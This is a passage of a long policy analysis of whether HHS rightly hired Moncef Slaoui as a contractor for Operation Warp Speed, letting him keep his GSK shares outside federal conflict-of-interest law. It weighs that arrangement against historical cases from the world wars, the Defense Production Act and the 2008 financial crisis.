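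The evidence on supervision is mixed. Slaoui answered to Azar and the president, but he told Swisher that before accepting he had insisted on being "empowered with no interference", according to the October 29 letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published. Independence usually suggests that someone is a contractor, but here it also suggests that Slaoui had more authority than a contractor should.

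Holman and Jorge also relied on section 3109 of title 5, which lets agencies bring in experts and consultants for temporary or intermittent work. Their second complaint quoted guidance from the federal personnel office that such experts count as employees. But the guidance refers to experts "appointed under" that section, and HHS had bought Slaoui's services from a company. The guidance therefore shows that being called a consultant does not exempt someone from the ethics laws, but not that Slaoui was an employee. On the three tests together, he looks more like an employee than a contractor, mainly because of his daily work, though the lack of an appointment leaves real doubt.

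### Work that contractors may not do

A contractor also may not perform inherently governmental functions, which US rules reserve for officials. A 1998 statute defines these to include binding the United States to act "by contract, policy, regulation, authorization, order, or otherwise", and significantly affecting private people's life, liberty or property. Warren and two other lawmakers quoted this definition to Azar in August 2020. They thought it "simply impossible" to be chief adviser of Warp Speed without doing any of these things.

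HHS had answered in July that ADV's contract barred its staff from such functions and that Slaoui would not make decisions about licensing products or awarding grants and contracts. A spokesperson later told NPR that a board of directors approved Warp Speed's investments every week. The board's members were the secretaries of HHS and Defense and people from the White House COVID-19 task force.

If the board really weighed Slaoui's recommendations, HHS could reasonably argue that he never committed public money himself. But this is a defense only against the charge that he did work forbidden to contractors. It does not show that he was a contractor, because many federal employees only give advice. Warren and colleagues correctly pointed out that section 208 covers advice too, but it would have applied to Slaoui's advice only if he was an employee.

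### The inspector general's two replies

Holman and Jorge's complaint of May 28 asked the HHS inspector general and the Office of Government Ethics to determine whether Slaoui was a special government employee, a temporary category. They argued that he held a leadership position, would instruct others and answered to senior officials. They added that he might instead be a regular employee, but their complaint focused on special government employee status.

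Robert DeConti, the assistant inspector general for legal affairs, replied on July 13 that Slaoui's appointment would probably last more than 200 days, which would exceed the limit for a special government employee, according to The New York Times. His office was therefore "not in a position to determine that the Department's decision was unreasonable" when it chose another arrangement, as quoted in The Hill's *Trump vaccine czar will not be required to disclose pharma ties*.

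DeConti was probably right about the 130-day limit. The law counts days of service, not the length of an appointment, so someone who works one day a week could stay all year. But for someone who works five days a week, 200 calendar days include about 143 days of service. If Slaoui worked every weekday from May 18, he would have reached the limit in mid-November, and his contract ran until March.

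But the 130-day limit separates special government employees from regular ones, not employees from contractors. A person who does an employee's work for 143 days doesn't become a contractor by exceeding the limit. Under Harmon's opinion, the agency should treat her as a regular employee, to whom stricter rules apply. In another opinion, the Justice Department warned that an adviser who wanted to keep a job at a private firm would face "significant and probably insurmountable problems" if he served more than 130 days. If he served 130 days or less, he could probably keep the job.

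DeConti's answer therefore ruled out only the kind of employment with the more lenient ethics rules, not the kind with the stricter ones. Slaoui could still have been a regular employee whom HHS had wrongly classified as a contractor. If so, he would normally have had to file a public financial report, and section 208 would have barred him from advising on GSK's award without a waiver.

After critical press coverage, DeConti wrote again on July 31 to clarify. Public Citizen's *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest* quotes the letter. DeConti wrote that anyone who believed HHS had misclassified Slaoui might go to the department's human resources office or the federal personnel office. Complaints about Slaoui's investments belonged with the HHS ethics division or the Office of Government Ethics, to which the groups had already addressed their first complaint.

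Public Citizen described the first reply as a "green light" for Slaoui to profit from contracts he would help award. That overstated the reply, since DeConti had declined to find the arrangement unreasonable but had not endorsed it. The arrangement continued, though. The groups now asked the inspectors general of HHS and the personnel office whether Slaoui was a regular employee, and raised the cases of de Notaristefani, Erhardt and Harrigan too. They sent a parallel request, *Complaint to HHS and OPM Re: Slaoui Employment Status* (Holman and Jorge), to the heads of the two agencies. The question therefore went partly to Azar, whose department had chosen the contract.

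### The case for the contract

HHS's main argument was that it had few people to choose from. Sarah Arbes, its assistant secretary for legislation, wrote to Clyburn in September 2020 that it was "virtually impossible" to find qualified people with no financial interests in companies making vaccines, treatments and similar products. KFF Health News found other examples that support her claim, including the academic overseeing the safety of several vaccines in clinical trials, who sat on the board of the drugmaker Gilead Sciences.

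Arbes gave a good reason to hire an insider, but not necessarily to hire one outside the ethics laws. A former executive can usually sell shares, and Slaoui had sold his Moderna options within days. The government's case is stronger if it needed Slaoui in particular. He would not sell his other shares, he would serve too long to be a special government employee, and he was not eligible for the waiver based on need, so a contract may have been the only practical way to hire him. Critics could reply that the law expects the government to choose someone else in such a case.

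HHS also told reporters that career ethics officers had reviewed Slaoui's "contractor status, divestiture and board resignations" and found that he met the department's standards. That finding bears on whether he acted in good faith and would have made any prosecution difficult. But the officers were applying the standards for contractors, so their finding holds only if he was correctly classified as one.

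Franklin Turner, the procurement lawyer NPR consulted, thought the arrangement "not entirely atypical" given Slaoui's expertise and the compressed schedule. He said a contract was probably quicker than hiring Slaoui as an employee and taking him through the federal ethics process. Speed was a legitimate reason to start him on a contract but a weaker reason to keep him on one until the following year, since HHS could have begun the ethics review in May and made him an employee when it was finished.

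### The conflict rules for contractors' staff

Part 3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, has a subpart on personal conflicts of interest among contractors' staff, but it is much narrower than section 208. It applies only to people who help an agency buy things, for example by planning purchases, drafting contract terms or evaluating bids. It does not cover someone who advises on the design of a clinical trial, no matter how much the advice is worth to a company.

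The contractor must collect information about its employees' financial interests, keep them off work where they have a conflict, and report violations to the government's contracting officer. In exceptional cases the agency can approve a plan to reduce the conflict, or waive the requirement. The employees' financial disclosures are not public. A contractor that ignores the rules may lose payment or the contract, but its employee does not commit a crime under section 208.

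Recommending which vaccines the government should buy looks like the kind of work this subpart covers. If so, ADV, a consulting firm whose contract depended on HHS, would have had to decide whether the head of HHS's most important program was too conflicted to discuss GSK. HHS instead based its public defense on the contract's special addendum, which let Slaoui keep the shares.

The government has been rewriting its entire purchasing rulebook since 2025, with little effect on the conflict-of-interest rules. The council in charge posted a new version of Part 3 on September 11, 2025, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). The federal personnel office, OPM, described the part as "retained with minimal deletions" when it adopted the text. The council proposed a permanent version in June 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig found kept the existing conflict-of-interest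 rules. An article in the National Law Review reported a shift toward "more flexible standards" on ethics and conflicts, which is consistent with that finding because an agency can keep a rule and relax the procedures around it. The council was still issuing proposals for other parts of the rulebook in September 2026, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

The rewrite left out a separate government proposal in the Federal Register (2025) to revise the rules on organizational conflicts. Those rules concern a firm's interests, not its employees'. They would apply if ADV advised HHS on a contract that ADV hoped to win, but they would not cover Slaoui's shares.

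### The same shares under four statuses

Suppose a retired executive owns $10 million of GSK shares, and HHS wants her advice on whether to fund GSK's vaccine. Her obligations under federal ethics law depend on whether HHS hires her as an employee or a contractor.

| Status | Disclosure | May she advise on the award while she owns the shares? | Can she defer tax if she sells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee in a senior post | Public report | Only with a (b)(1) waiver | Yes |
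| Special government employee | Usually a confidential report to the agency's ethics officials | Only with a (b)(1) waiver | No |
| Special government employee on an advisory committee | Usually a confidential report, which the appointing official reviews before granting a (b)(3) waiver | With a (b)(1) or (b)(3) waiver | No |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract requires; no public report | Yes, as far as section 208 is concerned | No |

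The tax column can matter a great deal to someone who has held shares for decades. An employee who has to sell can ask for a certificate of divestiture, which lets her postpone the capital gains tax. Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* (2010), she has 60 days to put the money into permitted investments, which the Code of Federal Regulations limits to US government debt and diversified funds. She pays tax immediately only on any gain she does not reinvest.

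If the shares cost her $2 million, for example, she gains $8 million by selling them. At a federal rate of 20 percent, she would ordinarily owe $1.6 million. With a certificate, she owes nothing for now if she reinvests the full $10 million. If she reinvests only $7 million, she pays tax on $3 million, or $600,000. She owes the rest of the tax when she sells the new investments.

The law explicitly excludes special government employees from this relief, and the exclusion is still in the U.S. Code. An expert who joins the government for four months may therefore face an immediate tax bill that a permanent official would not. Contractors are also ineligible because they are not officers or employees.

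This makes regular employment a less unattractive option for someone like Slaoui than it first appears. As a regular employee, he could have asked for a certificate that let him sell his GSK shares, defer the tax, and move the money into a diversified fund that also paid dividends. He would have given up his stake in GSK and possibly some income, but kept his retirement savings.

HHS could also have put an executive who would not sell her shares on an advisory committee. It could have certified that it needed her advice despite the shares, and anyone could have requested a copy of the certificate. But she would have been one member of a panel, and the officials it advised would have had to run the program themselves.

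Slaoui could keep the shares, advise on the award and help lead the program without a waiver or a public report only because he was a contractor. In May 2020 the watchdog group Accountable.US (2020) asked HHS for his confidential disclosure form in case he was not filing a public one, but contractors don't have to file either. In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill that would have required pandemic advisers like him to file public reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren and Porter Urge Investigation into Abuse of Contracting Law*, 2020).

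## Did the contract's safeguards work, and was the bargain defensible?

Because the ethics rules for federal employees did not apply to Slaoui, HHS relied mainly on the donation clause in his contract to keep him from profiting from decisions about GSK. He could keep his GSK shares but had to give NIH whatever they gained beyond the average drug stock. In the House subcommittee's September letter to ADV, Clyburn (2020) called this requirement "toothless" because Slaoui could put off paying until he and his wife had both died. The delay was a serious flaw, and the clause had another that drew less attention, but its basic idea was better than "toothless" suggests.

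### How strong an incentive was the donation clause?

Before counting dividends, the amount Slaoui would owe on a hypothetical $10 million stake depends on how his shares performed against the benchmark mutual fund.

| Case | Shares at the end | Change in the fund | He owes NIH | He keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares beat the fund | $13 million | Up 10 percent | $2 million | $11 million |
| Shares rise but lag the fund | $11 million | Up 20 percent | Nothing | $11 million |
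| Shares fall less than the fund | $9 million | Down 20 percent | $1 million or nothing | $8 million or $9 million |

The last case has two possible answers because the clause refers only to the fund's "increase". If a 20 percent fall counts as a negative increase, the shares needed to be worth only $8 million to match the fund, and he would owe $1 million even though he had lost money. If a fall counts as no increase, he would owe nothing.

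The clause works best when GSK is ahead of the fund. A decision tilted toward GSK would raise its shares relative to those of other drug companies, and the clause takes that relative gain. Once GSK has passed the fund, every further dollar goes to NIH, so Slaoui would have no financial reason to push the shares higher. A promise to donate every gain would have been cruder, since it would also have taken his gains from a rise in the whole stock market.

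When his GSK shares trail the fund, he owes nothing under the clause. In the second case the shares are worth $11 million, and he would owe money only if they rose above $12 million. If a generous award to GSK added $1 million to their value, he would keep all of it. He would also benefit from an award that prevented a loss. Suppose the fund is flat and his shares would fall to $9 million if Warp Speed turned down GSK's vaccine. An award that kept them at $10 million would leave him $1 million better off, and he would owe nothing.

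HHS could have fixed this by changing the clause so that Slaoui paid NIH when his GSK shares beat the fund and NIH paid him when they lagged it. He would then have earned the fund's return however GSK performed, but he could have got the same result by selling his GSK shares and buying the fund.

The delay weakened the clause even when GSK was ahead. Slaoui's wife was 50, so NIH might have had to wait some 35 years for a bequest. If the amount was fixed on his last day and carried no interest, $2 million due in 35 years is worth about $507,000 today at an interest rate of 4 percent. In present terms, the clause would have taken about a quarter of the extra gain and left his household the rest. But at 1.5 percent, close to what long-term US government bonds paid in 2020, the same payment is worth about $1.2 million.

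Slaoui also kept the dividends. GSK was then paying about 5 percent of its share price a year, so a $10 million stake would have paid him about $370,000 in his nine months of service. The formula subtracts dividends from the donation, which makes sense if the shareholder has used them to buy more shares. But Slaoui said he wanted the income, and if he spent it, the subtraction would have cut the $2 million donation in the first case to about $1.6 million.

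These sums should be weighed against what Slaoui could have gained by favoring GSK, which was probably not much. GSK was worth roughly $100 billion. If the whole $2.1 billion award had been profit, and none of it had gone to Sanofi, GSK's value would have risen by about 2 percent and Slaoui's stake by about $200,000. A successful vaccine might have been worth more to GSK than the award, but it would still have been one product of a very large company.

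Moderna was a much bigger temptation because its future depended on its vaccine. Slaoui told Science (2021) that he would have made "maybe" $8 million to $12 million more had he not taken the job and sold his Moderna holding. The most important safeguard was therefore an ordinary stock sale, unrelated to the donation clause. The sale could have come sooner, though. According to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021), he still held the options when he made his Rose Garden remark about early trial data, which he based on an email he had read that morning, his last as a Moderna director.

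One criticism of the Moderna sale seems mistaken. Accountable.US calculated that Slaoui could save up to $450,000 in taxes by donating his last-minute gain to charity. But he would also owe tax on that gain, and the deduction would mostly offset that tax, leaving him about even.

It is uncertain whether Slaoui ever owed NIH anything on GSK. ProPublica reported in September 2020 that GSK and the fund had both fallen, but not which had fallen further. Slaoui gave notice on January 12, 2021, and left on February 12, but neither HHS nor NIH appears to have published a calculation for his full term. A donation of zero would not in itself mean that the clause had failed, because he may have had no extra gain to give. But without a published calculation, the public has to rely on Slaoui and HHS to say whether he owed anything. Warren and colleagues also asked him in October 2020 who at ADV was responsible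 for enforcing the conflict-of-interest terms, and there is no public answer.

### Who made the decisions?

Slaoui's GSK shares mattered only if he could influence what happened to the company. HHS maintained that a board including two cabinet secretaries approved every award and that Slaoui committed no money. He described his role in several ways, depending partly on when he was speaking.

In September 2020 he told Science that General Perna was the ultimate decision-maker. In the same answer he said "we put together the overall plan", including the decision to spread the money across several vaccine technologies. A month later he told Kara Swisher that he and his colleagues discussed the options as scientists and came to a common view before deciding. "We make that decision," he said, and he added, "I do influence those decisions." He also agreed with Swisher that he could persuade people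 to direct money in ways that might benefit him, and said there could be a conflict of interest that someone should investigate.

Warren and colleagues read the interview as an admission that Slaoui made decisions, contrary to what HHS had told them in July. That is a fair reading of some of his words, but the passage they quoted also describes a group in which people listened to one another. Slaoui denied that he made decisions alone and told others to carry them out.

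He later described himself as having more power. He told Nocera and McLean that choosing the seven companies was "the most important and most far-reaching decision we had to make". He had announced the companies at a meeting where the White House coronavirus coordinator, Deborah Birx, was objecting to messenger RNA. He also said he turned down vaccines and treatments that people pressed on him through Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, and that Kushner accepted his answer.

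There is some reason to doubt both versions. While Slaoui was a contractor, he and HHS had a legal reason to play down his authority, and once the program had succeeded, he had a personal reason to play it up. The two versions are also compatible if the board nearly always accepted his recommendations. The best test would be how often the board rejected or changed his proposals, but HHS has not given an example. The clearest exception is AstraZeneca. Azar wanted that vaccine, partly because of Birx's objections, and put Robert Kadlec and Peter Marks in charge of the deal. Azar could therefore bypass Slaoui, but he seems to have done so rarely.

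Less is known about the award to Sanofi and GSK than about the program as a whole. According to Nocera and McLean, Slaoui chose Sanofi and set the terms, and no published account describes him stepping aside when GSK's vaccine came up. In October, Warren and colleagues asked him how far he had taken part in discussions that affected GSK or its competitors. He promised to answer their questions, but no reply appears to be public.

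In June, FDAnews' *Administration Targets Five Vaccine Candidates Under Operation Warp Speed* listed the reported front-runners as Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca, Merck and Pfizer. Eight weeks later, Sanofi and GSK had the program's largest award. The timing could look suspicious, but a more ordinary explanation for their absence from the list is that their vaccine was further behind. Moderna and AstraZeneca were already in mid-stage trials in June, while Sanofi and GSK did not begin testing theirs in people until September. Novavax, which used a similar protein technology, was also missing from the list and received a large award in July.

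Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to NPR, Slaoui and others narrowed about 100 candidates to 14 and then to eight, but the administration never published the full list. It also sent more than $6 billion of the program's money through a defense contract management firm, Advanced Technology International, instead of contracting with the vaccine makers directly. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Operation Warp Speed under House investigation*, Clyburn complained that the selection lacked transparency and had excluded "many vaccine experts". Slaoui might have had good reasons for preferring Sanofi and GSK to the other protein vaccines on the list, but nobody outside the program knows what they were or which vaccines lost out.

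### What came of the purchases

If Slaoui favored GSK, the terms of its award might look unusually generous, or its vaccine unusually weak. The table compares the main federal commitments of 2020. The figures for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson include money for development as well as doses.

| Developer | Technology | Commitment | Cost per dose | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion for 300 million doses | $4 | Other countries used it; US regulators never authorized it |
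| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | About $1.5 billion for 100 million | $15 | US authorization in February 2021; rare blood clots limited its use |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion for 100 million | $16 | Delayed until 2022; used mostly abroad |
| Pfizer | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million | $19.50 | US authorization in December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion for 100 million | $21 | Delayed until 2022; US regulators never authorized it |
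| Moderna | Messenger RNA | About $2.5 billion for 100 million | $25 | US authorization in December 2020 |

The Sanofi and GSK award was the largest single deal when the government announced it, but its cost per dose was comparable to that of other vaccines. Moderna's vaccine cost more per dose once development is included. Pfizer's cost slightly less, and its terms were much better for the public because the government would pay only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Sanofi and GSK could spend federal money on a vaccine that might never arrive. So could most of the other companies, since the program was meant to share the risk.

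AstraZeneca's deal was by far the cheapest, and it was the one deal Slaoui did not control. The low price was probably due more to AstraZeneca's insistence that it would not profit from the vaccine than to who negotiated for the government.

Novavax is the most useful comparison because its vaccine competed most directly with GSK's. The company had never brought a product to market and had recently dismissed its manufacturing team because it was running out of money, so someone determined to help GSK could easily have justified leaving it out. Warp Speed instead gave Novavax $1.6 billion, a few weeks before the award to Sanofi and GSK. Both protein vaccines then ran late because of what Nocera and McLean call scientific glitches outside the program's control. The delay to GSK's vaccine is therefore weak evidence for or against favoritism, since a rival in which Slaoui had no known stake had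 similar trouble.

The success of the other vaccines is equally weak evidence of whether GSK was a sound choice. If Slaoui had unconsciously favored GSK's candidate over a better protein vaccine among the 100 or so he and his colleagues considered, Pfizer and Moderna would still have had their vaccines authorized in December 2020, and the program would still have succeeded. The mistake would have cost up to $2.1 billion and left the program with a weaker reserve in case messenger RNA failed. Because messenger RNA worked, the program never had to rely on that reserve. Backing several technologies was wise, but it also meant that one biased choice could go unnoticed.

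To check for such a bias, an investigator would need the reasons for rejecting the other protein vaccines, the drafts of the deal and a record of what Slaoui said when the board discussed it. The public evidence suggests that an adviser without shares could easily have chosen Sanofi and GSK, which were among the world's largest vaccine makers and were working on an established technology. That makes serious favoritism less likely, but it doesn't rule out bias in the size or terms of the award.

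The best-documented weakness in Slaoui's dealings with industry involved Pfizer, in which he had no known shares. Pfizer's contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020, and in late summer the company raised that to 50 million. In November it said it would miss the target. By early December the projection was 22 million, then 18 million, and Pfizer released 16 million. The contract required little reporting about delays and did not specifically give the government the right to verify the reasons for them. Slaoui told NPR that he usually spoke to Albert Bourla, who would "just assure me" that the company was doing everything possible. Slaoui believed him, though he did not know the specifics.

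Pfizer says that it was fully transparent. It also had unusual bargaining power because it had refused development money, and Slaoui used what power the government had. When the company objected to designing its trial like the others, he told it that the government would buy its vaccine only if it could be compared with the others. Still, an official from outside the industry might have been less willing to accept a chief executive's assurances. Selling shares would not have addressed this problem, because it came from the same familiarity with the industry that made Slaoui useful.

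### Could HHS have found someone else?

HHS's claim that almost every qualified person had financial interests in the industry is plausible, but the department needed only one person willing to give them up.

Nocera and McLean report that HHS interviewed five candidates besides Slaoui. One finalist was Elias Zerhouni, according to KFF Health News' *Former Glaxo Executive Tapped To Lead Trump's Operation Warp Speed Push*. Like Slaoui, Zerhouni had industry ties, but he had also run NIH, so he had already worked under the federal ethics rules. HHS has not said whether he or the others would have sold their shares, or whether anyone asked them.

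Slaoui stood out because he alone said he could deliver a vaccine by the end of 2020, while the other five candidates doubted there would be one. He was right, and he had reason to be confident because he had followed Moderna's earlier work from its board. But it is risky to choose a leader because he is the only candidate who promises to meet the deadline. His other prediction that May, a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, was too optimistic "by an order of magnitude", as BioCentury put it. The doubters might have done the job well, though a leader who expected to fail might have pushed less hard.

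Even if Slaoui was the only suitable person, HHS did not have to accept these terms. It had at least three lawful alternatives in May 2020:

- It could have made him a regular employee and let him defer the tax on selling his GSK shares. He had been willing to sell his Moderna holding, and none of the published accounts mentions anyone offering him the deferral for GSK.
- It could have put a federal official in charge, such as Peter Marks, and had Slaoui serve on an advisory committee under a waiver. This would have been safer for the public's money but would have lost some of the drive he brought as the program's leader.
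- It could have kept the contract and improved it. HHS could have published his holdings at the start, had NIH calculate the donation, and required him to pay it on his last day. It could also have had someone else recommend the terms for GSK's award, though he would still have had a hand in decisions about its rivals.

HHS would find it hardest to justify not taking the third option. Slaoui's stated condition was that he would not sell his shares. A public list of holdings and a prompt payment would have let him keep the shares and their dividends, and a lawyer could perhaps have drafted the terms in a few days. He might have objected, but he later said he agreed with the need for transparency. If HHS really had no time in May, it could have amended the contract in June, before the award to GSK.

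### Speed, trust and precedent

The strongest argument for the arrangement is that delay was expensive. Slaoui told Science that the pandemic was costing the US economy $23 billion a day. On that figure, wasting the entire $2.1 billion award to Sanofi and GSK would have cost the country about as much as two hours of the pandemic. Hiring him was therefore worthwhile, despite his shares, if he brought widespread vaccination forward by even a day. Azar reasoned similarly about the program's budget, saying that a faster vaccine had "an infinite return on investment".

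Decent evidence suggests that the program saved time. Warp Speed helped build or expand 23 factories, and Carlo de Notaristefani, its head of manufacturing, said his team did work in six months that normally takes three years. Europe, which had ordered doses without doing much to increase manufacturing, waited months longer for them to become widely available. Noubar Afeyan credited Slaoui and Perna with making companies behave, but he is not a neutral witness, since his firm helped found Moderna, which received about $10 billion from the government.

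It is harder to say how much of the time saved was due to Slaoui. Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal research money, the Army handled much of the logistics, and Marks and Kadlec had designed the program before Slaoui arrived. He probably made a difference by choosing the technologies quickly and getting companies to run comparable trials. The argument from speed justifies hiring him, but it justifies the terms of his contract only if better terms would have slowed him down or driven him away. A prompt donation would hardly have delayed a trial.

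Slaoui's political independence also counts in his favor. He had no political ambitions, did not support the president and said repeatedly that he would resign if anyone interfered. When Trump asked him whether Pfizer had held back its results until after the election, he said no and explained why a company could not do that. A career official might have found that conversation harder. A retired executive with a comfortable income can afford to quit, which protects a program from political pressure.

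The critics were most persuasive when they conceded Slaoui's value and asked why the public had to accept the shares as well, an argument that holds even if he was honest and qualified. Warren and colleagues wrote that they would have "no objections" to his serving if he resolved his financial conflicts. Their argument in August had been weaker. They said then that leaving the conflicts in place seemed "to serve no purpose other than enriching him personally", according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information* (2020), but another purpose was to get him to take the job.

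Their answer was partly about public trust. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Warren and Porter argued that the program could succeed only if Americans believed its leaders were acting on scientific evidence and solely in the public interest. Slaoui's shares gave people a reason to doubt that. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told KFF Health News that with such conflicts "we don't know if these vaccines are being developed based on merit". The same calculation that favors hiring Slaoui implies that even a small drop in vaccination would have caused large losses.

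However, nobody seems to have shown that his shares caused such a drop, and there are reasons to think the effect was small. Slaoui helped decide which companies got money, but he did not decide whether a vaccine was safe. Independent boards monitored the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration authorized the vaccines. The first two available to Americans came from companies in which he no longer had a known stake. Trump probably threatened confidence much more when he suggested in August that a vaccine might arrive in time for the election. This worried the vaccine makers enough that their chief executives publicly promised to wait for proof of safety and efficacy.

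Some critics worry more about the effect on later appointments. Other experts, such as Scott Gottlieb and Mark McClellan, had accepted the ordinary federal limits on their investments when they ran the Food and Drug Administration. Slaoui got easier terms because he was in demand and refused to sell his shares, which gives the next sought-after executive a reason to refuse as well. He was the only one HHS said it could not do without, but it used the same contract for de Notaristefani, Erhardt and Harrigan. There is no public sign that any of those three had made keeping their shares a condition of serving.

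## How have other emergency programs handled insiders with a stake?

Other executives before Slaoui had kept a private stake while serving in an emergency. In both world wars, American companies kept paying executives who had gone to Washington to run war production. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury Secretary had sold his shares in his old bank but still needed permission to deal with it, and Treasury had to write conflict-of-interest rules for the contractors it hired. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the British government had similar trouble with their advisers in the pandemics of 2009 and 2020.

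### Dollar-a-year men

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, it had few officials who understood industries such as steel and copper, so it recruited executives who did. Because US law generally forbade agencies to accept unpaid work, the government paid many of them a dollar a year, and their companies often kept paying their salaries.

At first, committees of executives advised the government on purchases from their own industries. Congress responded in August 1917 with a clause in the Lever Act, a wartime law on food and fuel. The clause barred anyone who advised the government, paid or unpaid, from promoting a contract in which he had a financial interest. The government then broke up the committees. Each industry formed a new committee to represent the sellers, while the War Industries Board, which also employed many businessmen, handled the buying. The Lever Act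 clause might well have covered an adviser like Slaoui, regardless of how his contract classified him.

The dollar-a-year men returned when the United States began to rearm in 1940. An old criminal law barred officials from doing government business with companies in which they had a stake. A steel executive therefore could not sign a contract with his own firm, but he could help set policy for the whole steel industry.

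In 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman to investigate the defense program, and the committee sharply criticized the practice in its report of January 1942. It was worried about more than bribery, and argued that these men "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached as managers", in a passage that the socialist writer Irving Howe (1942) quoted that month. It meant their views on taxes, on who should pay for new factories, and on how much profit a war contract should allow. Howe expected the government to remove some of the men but thought it would make no difference, because he blamed private ownership itself.

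The most serious charge concerned the conversion of factories from civilian goods to weapons. Makers of refrigerators and other household products were profiting from civilian sales, and a dollar-a-year man from such an industry might be slow to order an end to civilian production. Robert Guthrie, an official at the War Production Board, resigned in early 1942 and accused the board's dollar-a-year men of delaying conversion. The committee devoted a 32-page report to his charges, according to a library catalog entry for the U.S. Senate (1942). An official with this kind of conflict could do harm by delaying restrictions on his own firm, even if he never steered a contract to it.

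Donald Nelson, a Sears, Roebuck executive whom President Roosevelt had just put in charge of the board, defended the practice. He told the committee that the experts he needed could not meet their family commitments on a government salary. Truman disliked the arrangement but did not try to stop it, and the board kept its dollar-a-year men.

The committee did more good by watching the program than by changing who ran it. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits its hearings with improving production and saving millions of dollars. Some of the worst abuses it found had little to do with dollar-a-year men, and the government would have needed plant inspectors even if it had removed every insider from Washington. A U.S. Senate history of the committee describes an aircraft engine plant where managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork on bad parts to pass the parts off as usable. An Army official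 testified that three engines on the loading dock, supposedly ready to ship, could not have gone into an airplane.

### Unpaid executives under the Defense Production Act

Congress made the practice permanent in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 710 of the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense, authorizes him to employ people "of outstanding experience and ability" without pay. The section originally came with exemptions from several conflict-of-interest statutes, including the forerunner of section 208.

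Congress tightened the section in 1955. It told agencies to use full-time, salaried staff as far as possible and to give unpaid executives mainly advisory posts. An executive could fill another kind of post only if it required someone with exceptional experience whom the agency could not hire full-time on a salary. Even then, he could only advise on policy, and a salaried official had to make the policy decisions. The agency's head had to certify in writing that the appointment was necessary, that the job required outstanding ability, that the person had it, and that nobody suitable would take the job full-time on a salary.

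The 1955 law also required each appointee to publish in the government's official journal the names of all companies in which he owned stock or held a post, or had done so in the previous 60 days. He had to update the list every six months. If HHS had appointed Slaoui under those terms, anyone could have read about his ties to GSK, Lonza and Medicxi in the summer of 2020.

Congress later amended these rules twice, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. In 1992 it replaced the published list with a confidential report to the agency, for appointees who did not have to file a public report. The agency now publishes only the appointee's name, position and private employer. In 2009 Congress repealed the exemptions from the conflict-of-interest statutes. It also removed an instruction to agencies to avoid conflicts "to as great an extent as possible", presumably because the ordinary ethics laws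 now covered such conflicts.

An unpaid executive under section 710 is therefore subject to section 208 like any other federal employee. Descriptions of the act as a way around the conflict-of-interest statutes are out of date. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, lets the heads of agencies with duties under the act make these appointments but does not restore the exemptions.

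HHS had such duties in 2020, so it could probably have hired Slaoui this way. That would not have solved his problem, because section 208 would have applied to his GSK shares. Azar would also have had to certify that no suitable person would take the job for a salary. Before 2009, the hiring provision might have given Slaoui some of the freedom he wanted, though its exemptions had exceptions.

Section 710 also allows the president to train a reserve of executives to fill senior government posts in a national defense emergency. The reserve could reduce the problems of hasty hiring like Slaoui's, because an ethics office could review reservists' holdings before an emergency and the reservists could decide in advance what they were willing to sell. The section provides for their training and travel costs but does not require such a review.

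All of this is in force for now, but most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. On September 1, 2026, Congress passed a stopgap bill that moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If an emergency began during a lapse, the government could not appoint executives this way.

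A pending House bill would extend the act to 2031 and reorganize the reserve to admit "private persons with unique expertise", without defining the term. Reserve units would report to a new subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that the bill would also deny the act's financial incentives to any company if at least 20 percent of a class of its shares is owned by the president, the vice president, a member of the committee that coordinates the act, or one of their close relatives. That limit would apply to a family business but not to a large holding in a large company, such as Slaoui's $10 million in GSK, which was about 0.01 percent of the company.

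### Paulson and Friedman in 2008

Henry Paulson was chief executive of the investment bank Goldman Sachs before he became Treasury Secretary in July 2006. He owned nearly $500 million of its stock and sold it on taking office. As a regular government employee, he could defer the capital gains tax. He agreed to stay out of matters involving Goldman.

The arrangement worked for two years. Then, in September 2008, the financial system began to collapse, and Goldman was one of the firms in danger. On September 16 the Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG, which owed Goldman billions of dollars. The next day officials granted Paulson a waiver to deal with his old firm, because they judged that the government's need for him outweighed the risk that a reasonable person would question the government's integrity. They could use that test because Paulson no longer had a financial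 interest in Goldman. That left only the appearance of partiality, for which the rules are more flexible than section 208.

The public learned about the waiver almost a year later, when The New York Times obtained it along with Paulson's calendars. He had spoken to Goldman's chief executive about two dozen times in the week of the AIG rescue. Many of those calls may have been necessary, since Goldman was at the center of the crisis, and the Federal Reserve, not Treasury, made the AIG loan. But AIG later used government money to pay Goldman $12.9 billion it owed. Paulson would have had a personal stake in that payment if he had kept his shares, so selling them made his position defensible even after his recusal had failed.

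Stephen Friedman's case went worse. He chaired the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York while he sat on the board of Goldman, which he had once led, and owned its shares. The Federal Reserve's rules allowed this until September 21, 2008, when Goldman became a bank holding company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The rules barred someone in his position at the New York Fed from being a director or shareholder of such a company.

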